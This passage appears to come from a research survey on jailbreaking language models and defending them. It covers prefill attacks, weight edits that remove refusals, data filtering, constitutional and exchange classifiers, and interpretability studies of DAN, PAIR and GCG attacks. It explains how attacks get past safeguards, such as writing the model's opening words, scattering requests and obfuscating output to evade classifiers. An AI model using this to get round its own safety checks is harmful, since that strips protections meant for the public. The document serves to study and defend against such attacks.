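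| Exit | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | Sentence completion | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After layer 15 | 4% | 2% | 51.9% | 31.0% |
| After layer 18 | 12% | 0% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| After layer 21 | 12% | 12% | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Full model | 28% | 28% | 79.2% | 62.1% |

The early exits were harder to jailbreak than the full model. The effect was much weaker on Llama 2, where attacks succeeded on 36% of HarmBench requests at the earliest exit and 44% at full depth, a difference of only four requests out of 50.

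The early exits were also less capable, so their resistance may not be a safety benefit of stopping early. Najmuldeen and Mousavi found that adding a suffix to ordinary test questions did little further damage at most exits, which rules out the explanation that the suffixes themselves had made the early exits incapable of answering. But an exit that was weaker to begin with may still have failed to produce the harmful answer for that reason. The exit after layer 18 is the most interesting case because it resisted better than the full Llama 3 and nearly matched it on general knowledge, though it was well behind on sentence completion.

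These experiments don't support the idea that refusal is concentrated in the last layers. They also can't show where refusal is located, because each exit has its own newly trained parts and the rates were measured on requests with GCG suffixes, not plain requests.

### What the attacker needs

Erasing a direction and silencing experts both require control of the running model. Further training requires either the weights or an account with a fine-tuning service. The provider of such a service keeps the model on its own computers, sees the training examples and can close the account. When someone trains a downloaded model, no provider sees the examples or can cut off access.

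The cost depends mostly on the model's size. Te Lintelo and colleagues ran their eight models on two data-centre GPUs with 94 gigabytes of memory each. The largest open models need much more. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Maier reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill about 30 such GPUs. An attacker can rent that much hardware, but few people have it at home.

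The skill needed to remove a model's refusals is a weaker barrier than it looks, because only one person needs to have it. That person can publish the altered copy, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without knowing how the change was made.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

One response is to repair the experts that jailbreaks exploit. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary safety training can teach the router to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse, while leaving the unsafe experts unchanged. When they restored the original routing in a model trained this way, the safety gains collapsed.

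Their method, RASA, starts with pairs of prompts that ask for the same harmful thing, one refused and one a successful jailbreak. For each expert it computes

Δ = P(active | successful jailbreak) − P(active | refused request)

and then trains only the experts with a high Δ to refuse, while the routing stays fixed. A second stage trains the router to treat the jailbreak like the plain request. Without that stage, one of the models refused noticeably more harmless requests.

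On three models with between 1 and 47 billion parameters, RASA blocked nearly all the single-message jailbreaks tested and resisted an attack designed with knowledge of the method. But Liang and colleagues designed RASA to stop attackers who can only write prompts, so their results don't show that a repaired model resists someone who silences experts or retrains it. The method might make silencing harder, since it teaches more experts to refuse, and te Lintelo and colleagues also recommend spreading safety more widely. Even then, the owner of a copy could fine-tune the repaired experts again.

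In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model's weights so that the attacks recover little harmful capability. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues) re-examined this defence and another, and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. A developer can simulate only some of the ways to retrain a model. An attacker with a copy can keep trying others, and the developer can't fix that copy.

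### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer who accepts that someone will remove the model's refusals can instead try to limit the dangerous knowledge it contains. EleutherAI argues for filtering training data because a jailbroken model that never learned how to do something dangerous is unlikely to be much help with it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, tested the idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did poorly on proxy questions for this knowledge but matched the unfiltered models on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, which was more than ten times better than existing defences added after pretraining. By contrast, fine-tuning on ten examples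 had been enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The models and measures differ, but the gap makes sense because removing refusals only exposes knowledge a model already has, and an attacker would first have to teach that knowledge to a filtered model.

Anthropic got a similar result when it used a classifier to remove potentially harmful information from pretraining data and trained new models on the rest. The new models had less harmful knowledge, and their other abilities were no worse.

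Even when filtering works, the model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its prompt or that it found with a search tool. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave out papers on a particular pathogen, but there is no separate body of text to remove for fraud, because a model that can write good business letters can also write fraudulent ones.

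Hacking ability is hard to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. According to Maier, the company found that hacking ability had grown as a by-product of broad training, and traced it to security material in the data used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

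The company then compared the released model with a similar version trained without the removal. The models had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that K3 had solved 33.3% and a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 85.7%.

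Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and put K3.1 Pro below an open model that people could already use. But the score still rose by 47.7 percentage points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, compared with the 57.2 points it would have risen without filtering. The model therefore kept about five sixths of its new hacking ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the released model on simulated networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June 2026, on three new networks, although neither completed the hardest one. This is consistent with Moonshot's claim to be some months behind the best closed models. It also means that the model was still a very capable hacking tool after filtering, and nobody can recall it now that it has been released.

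Moonshot's comparison doesn't show whether retraining would restore the missing 9.5 points. The resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* probably doesn't carry over to K3.1 Pro, because the models in that study had never seen the filtered text. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so it starts with whatever K3 had already learned about security. An attacker would also be giving specialised practice to a model that already programs well, which should be easier than teaching it a new subject. For most purposes, attackers might not retrain the model at all, since it already solves four fifths of the tasks.

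## Exploiting the interface and the filters around the model

Someone who controls an open-weight model can also jailbreak it without changing it. They write the first words of its answer, called a prefill, and the model continues from there. Some hosted services have allowed prefills too, but a host can withdraw the option and can check the answer before the user sees it.

### Writing the start of the answer

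Given a request x, a model normally draws its first token from probabilities that depend only on the request and whatever came before it:

y₁ ~ P(· | x)

A prefill fixes the first k tokens, a₁ to aₖ, so the first token the model chooses is

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, a₁ … aₖ)

The weights and the request are the same whether the model or the attacker writes the opening of the reply. The model continues the sequence of tokens, and nothing in the sequence marks a prefilled opening as someone else's work. GCG has to search for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, while a prefill lets the attacker write that opening directly.

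Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, attribute the effect to safety training. This training often makes a model very likely to begin its response to a harmful request with a refusal, but has less influence on what follows an opening that already complies. They cite *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) for the idea that alignment can be "shallow" in this sense, because the first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses.

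Some invented probabilities show the consequence. A model opens its answer to a harmful request agreeably 1% of the time. After an agreeable opening it goes on to help 90% of the time, and after a refusing one 0.1% of the time. Asked plainly, it helps with probability

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01

With an agreeable prefill, the probability is 90%. If the developer trains the model further, until it opens agreeably only once in 10,000 times, the rate without a prefill falls to about 0.1%, but the rate with one is still 90%.

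To lower that second figure, the model has to be able to stop partway through an answer. If it had a 5% chance of stopping at each sentence, it would finish a 20-sentence answer 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. With a 20% chance, it would finish about 1% of the time, though it might give away something useful before stopping. Teaching this would take training examples that start to comply and then break off, and a developer won't collect those by rewarding answers that are good from the first word.

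### Fifty open models

Struppek and colleagues tested 50 models from six providers on 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 strategies for writing the opening of the model's answer (the prefill), with five variants of each for every request. Another model wrote most of these prefills. They also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, so the baseline had as many attempts as all the strategies together. Two judge models scored the answers without seeing the prefills, and an attempt counted as successful only if both found the answer substantially helpful for causing harm.

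The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. A strategy counted as successful on a request if any of its five variants worked. For nearly every model, close to 100% of requests succeeded with at least one of the 115 prefills.

The baseline with an equal number of attempts matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests when asked each one 115 times without prefill. Most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also often gave harmful answers when plain requests were repeated. Prefill somewhat weakens the already weak safeguards of these models, whereas Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most requests until the researchers wrote the opening of their answers.

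Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family. In one Qwen3 family of reasoning models, the larger ones were easier to attack. The shallow-alignment explanation would predict this, since a model with more parameters doesn't necessarily learn to recover from a bad start.

But how well an agreeable opening works depends on its wording. On average across six recent model set-ups, a generic expression of agreement succeeded on only 19.6% of requests. Agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%, and the best strategy, which was more elaborate, succeeded on 73.7%. Openings that broke up or scrambled the text did badly. These models often still refuse after a few compliant words, so an attacker needs an opening that commits the answer more firmly.

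In a reasoning model, an attacker can prefill either the chain of thought or the answer. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, the harmful material usually appeared in the reasoning, and the model often refused in its final answer. They counted these cases as successes because the material was well organised and anyone running the model can read it. A service that never shows the raw reasoning would have withheld most of this material.

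Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant model. The best general strategy succeeded on about 32% of requests, though at least one of the 115 prefills worked on 75% of them. A prefill tailored to the way this model reasons about harm raised the success rate of a single strategy to 54.8%, and a version that also cut the reasoning short raised it to 83.8%.

With prefills in its reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B failed on only 25% of requests, even though one successful attempt out of 115 was enough to count as a failure. It usually noted that the request wasn't allowed and refused. When the set-up bypassed the reasoning, it failed on at least 99%. OpenAI had evidently trained the model to check requests while reasoning, so bypassing the reasoning removed that protection. Struppek and colleagues then wrote a tailored opening, without much effort, that succeeded on 92.2% of requests with the reasoning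 left in. A developer who tested only general prefills in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was fairly safe.

The researchers also tested copies of three models whose refusals someone had removed by editing the weights. With five attempts per request, the copy of Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct to 91.6% and GPT-OSS-120B to 98.3%. Prefills achieve similar rates when an attacker can try all 115 of them. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, editing the weights is much more efficient per attempt, since the best general prefill strategy reached only 32% with five attempts. On GPT-OSS, the two methods are about equally efficient.

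Most of the 179 requests were for general information, so the results may not hold for technical problems that require long reasoning. The judges were also models, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model, has the same weakness. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With one short prefill, the same for every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. The 0.3% figure would look excellent in a safety report, but it gives almost no information about how the model responds to a prefill. Moonshot also removed security material from the training data. That protection doesn't depend on refusals, so it should still limit what a prefilled K3.1 Pro can do, though only by the modest amount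 the company measured.

FAR.AI, the non-profit research institute behind both studies, had reported in May 2026 that an attack on another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, relied on prefill access. Its *Security Stress Test* points out that people with little skill can reuse a fixed attack string on many requests.

### What a hosted service lets users write

Prefill has ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for developers, recommended it for getting answers in a fixed format, skipping introductory remarks and keeping Claude in character during role play. If a program expects a list, the developer can write the opening bracket and Claude will start with the first item. Anthropic didn't offer prefill with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering.

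Anthropic has since withdrawn prefill from several models. It announced in its *Claude Platform release notes* in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't support prefills, and in June that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reject them with an error. The entries don't give a reason, so they aren't evidence that jailbreaks prompted the change. Users can no longer attack these models with prefills through the API. Developers who used prefill for formatting can instead use structured outputs, a feature that makes answers conform to a format specified in advance.

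OpenAI seems to have kept prefill unavailable. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer who told a customer on OpenAI's forum that there were no plans to allow it. The engineer regretted this because the feature is so useful.

An API may still let customers supply earlier turns of a conversation, including turns attributed to the model. An attacker can use them to invent a history in which the model has already been complying. Forbidding supplied turns would break the many applications that store the conversation themselves and send it back with each new message, but a service can check that parts of the history are genuine. When a customer returns a piece of Claude Fable 5.1's earlier reasoning, the API checks whether anything before it has changed. According to Anthropic, accounts created since the end of August 2026 get an error if something has.

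The chat template is another point where the software has to keep users out of the model's turn. A service inserts each message into the template before converting the text to tokens. If the software converted a user's imitation of a template marker into the real reserved token, the user could end their own turn from inside the message box and begin the model's, gaining a prefill that the service never meant to offer. Services can avoid this conversion by processing users' text separately and never letting it produce reserved tokens, so that an imitation marker reaches the model as ordinary characters. The model may still react to the resemblance, so the defense also depends partly on training.

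People who run an open model can also omit the template or use a different one. Safety training mostly uses conversations in the model's own format, so refusals may be less reliable outside it, for the same reason they can be less reliable in an unusual language.

Decoding settings, which control how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities, can weaken refusals without changing any text. A temperature T changes each probability to

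P_T(token) ∝ P(token)^(1/T)

If a model has only two possible openings, and the refusing one is 99 times as likely as the agreeable one at a temperature of 1, doubling the temperature reduces the odds to √99, or about 10 to 1. The probability of the agreeable opening rises from 1% to about 9%. Higher temperatures also make every later token less predictable, so the answer tends to get worse.

Hosted services can also limit these settings. Anthropic rejects requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that change the temperature or either of two related settings from their defaults. Users who run a downloaded model can choose all of them.

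### The gap between two filters

Preventing users from writing the start of the model's answer doesn't stop attacks that arrive as ordinary messages. To defend against those, a provider can add classifiers. A classifier that reads the answer and recognises harmful instructions can block them whether they were produced by a prefill, a suffix or a long series of examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining school-level chemistry and prohibits content about obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers in each category, and software added variations by paraphrasing, translating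 and applying known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained the classifiers on these examples and a large pool of harmless conversations. To cover a new danger, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen, so after every token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The service stops the answer when the estimate crosses a threshold. How the service connects the classifier to the model matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. During testing, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most requests in a domain. In fact, a programming error was letting users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

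Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got it to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version. In an automated test, this version refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not the practical version, though people often quote the two results together.

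Filters that check the question and the answer separately can miss a leak that shows only when the two are read together. Suppose the guessing game has one filter that blocks questions about the secret word and another that blocks answers containing it. A player pastes in a sweet shop's price list and asks what the model's favourite item costs. The question passes the first filter because it appears to be about prices, and the answer, "£3.20", passes the second because it doesn't contain the secret word. Together they reveal that the word is marzipan, the only item on the list at that price.

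Anthropic's later testing found attacks that used this gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two groups. Reconstruction attacks scatter a request through harmless-looking material and leave the model to put it together, so the input classifier sees only the pieces. Output obfuscation makes the model disguise its answer as something innocent, sometimes so well that nobody could interpret it without the prompt. Some disguises are ordinary encodings, which a capable output filter could read by itself. The harder cases use a private meaning established in the conversation. Sharma and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, but the classifier had to recognise the attempt before the model used the code.

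### Reading the question and answer together

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then reads the answer as the model writes it, with the prompt still in view. A scattered request often becomes recognisable in the answer, because the model has to assemble the pieces to respond. An attacker who invents a code now has to get it past a classifier that has also seen the explanation of the code.

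Paid testers tested the two designs by looking for strategies that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The separate filters had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. Four of the 13 strategies got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One strategy did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

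These are failures per query sent during the search, so they aren't comparable with attack success rates. A tester may send thousands of queries before finding a strategy that works, and can then reuse it on many questions.

The joint check had about half the failure rate of the separate filters, but there were only 15 failures in total. If the two designs were equally strong and the failures were independent, the joint check would still come out at least this far ahead about a quarter of the time. The filters also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate filters and Claude Opus 4 for the joint one. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much, because earlier work had found that the classifier's strength matters more than the model it protects.

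They went on to build two cheaper systems that also read the whole exchange:

| System | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate filters | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
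| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Together, the three joint systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. By the same calculation, a result this favourable would occur about one time in twenty if joint checking made no difference. This is better evidence than any single row provides, though the later tests used different questions and payments, and all the tests were Anthropic's own. The mechanism also supports joint checking, because the classifier gets information that the separate filters lacked.

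### Making the check cheap

Running a capable classifier on every token of every conversation is expensive. A cascade reduces the cost by using a cheap first stage on everything and a better second stage only on what the first stage flags. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the first passes on a fraction f, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

In the system with two classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, partly because its second stage was a newer, better-optimised model. Switching to that model alone cut the exchange classifier's compute to a third.

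The first stage can afford many false alarms because they lead only to a second check. What it misses is more serious, because the second stage never sees it. The chance of blocking an attack is

P(first stage flags it) × P(second stage flags it, given that the first did)

so a perfect second stage can't compensate for a first stage that overlooks a new kind of attack. For this reason, the researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests.

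Since most of the remaining cost was in the first stage, the next system replaced it with a linear probe. A probe reads the activations that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer, so it doesn't need to process the text again. At each token it calculates

P(harmful) = σ(W · activations + b)

where W is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ converts the result into a probability. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic going to the second stage, the average cost falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

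Training the probe raised a problem of timing. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge each token as it arrives. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that paragraph. To avoid this, the researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and then weighted the errors at each position t by

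wₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z/τ)

where zₜ is the average score at that position, the sum runs over all positions, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. If an exchange had three positions with scores of −4, −4 and 4, the last would get over 99.9% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening paragraph as harmless without penalty, as long as it recognises the harmful part when it comes. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm. The averaging prevents a single odd token from stopping an answer.

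On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost as few as a classifier that needs much more compute, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers, since the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose how much weight to give each one using the same exchanges they tested on, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is. The recorded attackers also hadn't been trying to fool a probe.

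People who could adapt their attacks spent about 1,700 hours testing the final system and found one high-risk failure. None of their strategies got it to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Anthropic also ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, but most of the difference isn't due to the new design. When Cunningham's team rebuilt the separate filters, that version refused only 0.073% of queries, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any queries that the system was right to block. If attempts to get help with weapons are much rarer than one query in 2,000, most of the people the system stops have harmless questions, and many of them probably work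 in biology or chemistry. A service can reduce the inconvenience by offering an alternative to refusal. Claude Fable 5, for example, runs classifiers on requests and during the answer, and developers can have refused requests sent to another model.

The clean results also reflect who was attacking. Nobody in the paid programme found a strategy that got the two-classifier system to answer all the questions in full detail. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Paid testers with a few dozen hours each are a reasonable stand-in for most attackers, but not for a well-funded team. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of two later hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for less than an estimated $14,000. This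 leaves open what an attacker could find by spending more.

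## What different jailbreaks do inside the model

A persona prompt, a GCG suffix and an edited set of weights can all get a model to answer the same harmful request. If they all caused the same internal failure, developers could stop them all with one repair. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that jailbreak prompts inhibit the refusal direction, which could be that shared failure. Other measurements suggest that only some jailbreaks do this.

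### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Researchers scale it to length 1 and score a new prompt by how far its activations extend in that direction. They can compute the difference at any token, and the result depends on which token they choose.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the chat template, which comes just before the answer. They had noticed that models refused much less often without the template tokens that follow the request, which suggested that the decision to refuse might form at those tokens.

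When a model mistakenly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it had refused. By the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests it had accepted. The activations at the earlier position therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the later position whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the directions computed at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, which means they were nearly perpendicular.

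Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the directions differ in meaning. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request, such as one to make a cake, could cause harm, and required them to answer "Certainly" or "No". The models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

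In a comment on the researchers' LessWrong post about the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that "No" is an answer, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. An example in Zhao and colleagues' conference slides fits this reading. When the request was harmful and the model answered "Certainly", adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which denies that the request was harmful. The test is therefore better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about what the refusal direction represents.

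Two scores allow for several kinds of failure. In this invented example, a harmless request scores 0 on both and a plain harmful request scores 10 on both:

| Prompt | Recognised harm | Refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 |
| Plain harmful request | 10 | 10 |
| Jailbreak A | 9 | 1 |
| Jailbreak B | −2 | 7 |
| Jailbreak C | 1 | 1 |

A monitor that flagged recognised-harm scores above 5 would catch A but miss B and C, while one that flagged refusal scores above 5 would catch only B. If the model answers B despite B's high refusal score, something else must also affect whether the model refuses.

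### Persona prompts, rewrites and code

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found all three patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and similar ones in Qwen 2.5 7B. They computed the two directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then used them to score successful prompts from three attacks. DAN persona prompts resembled jailbreak A because refusal fell but the model still registered harm. PAIR's rewrites resembled B, with recognised harm below zero and refusal active. CodeAttack prompts, which disguise a request as a programming task, resembled C and scored close to harmless prompts.

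The PAIR result contradicts the claim that every jailbreak suppresses refusal. Chua and colleagues make that claim in their list of contributions, but elsewhere they say, more accurately, that attacks suppress one or both directions.

The separation also depends on the layer. In Llama, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and furthest apart in the late layers, so researchers who examined only layer 12 could have mistaken them for a single signal.

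Chua and colleagues then computed the harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of answers. Once the model was answering, DAN and PAIR produced strong signals for both, similar to those in other harmful answers. The signals for CodeAttack were weaker but still distinct from those in harmless answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that recognition returns too late to stop an answer the model has already committed to. However, they plotted each group at the token where its signal peaked. This shows that recognition returned, but it may overstate how strong recognition was through most of the answer.

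A more detailed study complicates the PAIR result. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) split the activations of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters into hundreds of thousands of features. They looked for features that a harmful request pushes towards activating but that other active features suppress. In their illustration, a fictional frame activates features for stories, which suppress a feature that refusal depends on.

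When PAIR rewrote refused requests into successful jailbreaks, the suppression acting on the highest-ranked of these features rose two- to fourfold, and their activation fell by up to 80%. Some fall was likely because the features were selected for being more active on refused prompts. The interventions provide stronger evidence. Switching off a single feature turned up to 82.5% of refusals into compliance, and strengthening its suppressors raised compliance without any change to the prompt. Doing the same to random features had no such effect.

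These results don't have to conflict with those of Chua and colleagues. The refusal direction sums many contributions, so it can stay active while a feature that matters for a particular request becomes inactive. The two studies also used different models. Even so, an active refusal direction under PAIR does not by itself show that the model's refusal mechanism is intact.

### What role play changes before the answer begins

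Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied role play by intervention as well as measurement. They wrote four role-play texts to wrap around a request and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form, so that the difference between the two would mostly reflect harm.

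Suppose r is the difference between the average activations for the harmful requests and their twins when asked plainly, and δ is the same difference inside the role play. The share of the original contrast that survives is

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A ρ near 1 means role play left the contrast as strong as before, and a ρ near 0 means little of it remained. When role play turned refusals into other answers, ρ in the late layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens that open the model's turn. This matches the DAN pattern, in which the model registers harm but the refusal signal is weak.

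When the model still refused despite the role play, ρ at those template tokens was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. Most of the contrast was lost in these cases too, so its weakening can't fully explain which requests succeed. Most of the comparisons also removed a system message when adding the role play, but Gemma's prompts never had one, and Gemma showed the same pattern.

Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the activations at the template tokens without changing the prompt. Adding back the missing contrast restored refusal on every request in some set-ups. Removing the contrast from plain harmful requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. They built and tested these edits on the same requests, so the percentages are probably too high, but later edits also reduced harmful answers on requests that weren't used to build them.

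The edits that countered the fictional scenario raised the refusal rate for the harmless twins by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Activations at this position clearly influence refusal, but pushing them towards refusal blocks harmless requests as well.

The parts of a role-play text also depended on each other. Without a persona, adding a scenario to the task instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding a persona to both raised it by another 12.4. In Llama, replacing the outputs of three attention heads (units that move information between tokens) with their outputs from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points. Inserting the heads' outputs from the scenario prompt into the prompt without the scenario raised it by only 20.5, so these heads account for much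 of the scenario's effect but can't reproduce all of it.

### How a suffix crowds out the request

GCG suffixes also act on the last tokens before the answer. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) produced 1,200 of these suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, tested them on 741 harmful requests, and then repeated the main checks on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B.

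They took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention along one route at a time. Stopping the final template tokens from attending to the suffix made the attack fail almost every time, while blocking other routes did so only occasionally. Copying the attention results at those template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks succeed, so the suffix has most of its effect before the model starts its response.

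To measure the suffix's influence, they divided up the attention update to the last template token. If Y is the whole update and Yₛ is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's share is

⟨Yₛ, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. For example, if Y is (4, 0) and the suffix contributes (3.6, 1), the suffix's share is 0.9, and the other tokens, including the request, account for the remaining 0.1. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, and in some layers they contributed nearly the whole update. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

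Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to hijack more strongly (rank correlation 0.55). That is only a correlation, but when the researchers weakened the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's text, GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores on two general tests dropped by about two points at most.

These results partly support the idea that a suffix has the same effect as erasing the refusal direction, but without requiring access to the model's weights. Arditi and colleagues had found that suffixes suppress that direction and redirect attention in the heads that contribute to it. Hijacking may explain the suppression, since a request that barely reaches the final tokens can't trigger much refusal there.

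The two attacks still differ. Erasing the direction removes one component of the activations and leaves the rest of the request's influence intact, while a suffix displaces the request's influence more generally. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the size of the suffix's contribution but did not determine which directions it strengthens. They also found that suffixes helped even when the answer already had an agreeable opening, so suffixes do more than produce that opening.

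### Prefills and changed weights

A prefill comes after the prompt, and attention draws only on earlier tokens, so the prefill can't change the prompt's scores for harm and refusal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) asked why the model complies anyway. A short agreeable prefill cut Qwen 2.5 1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

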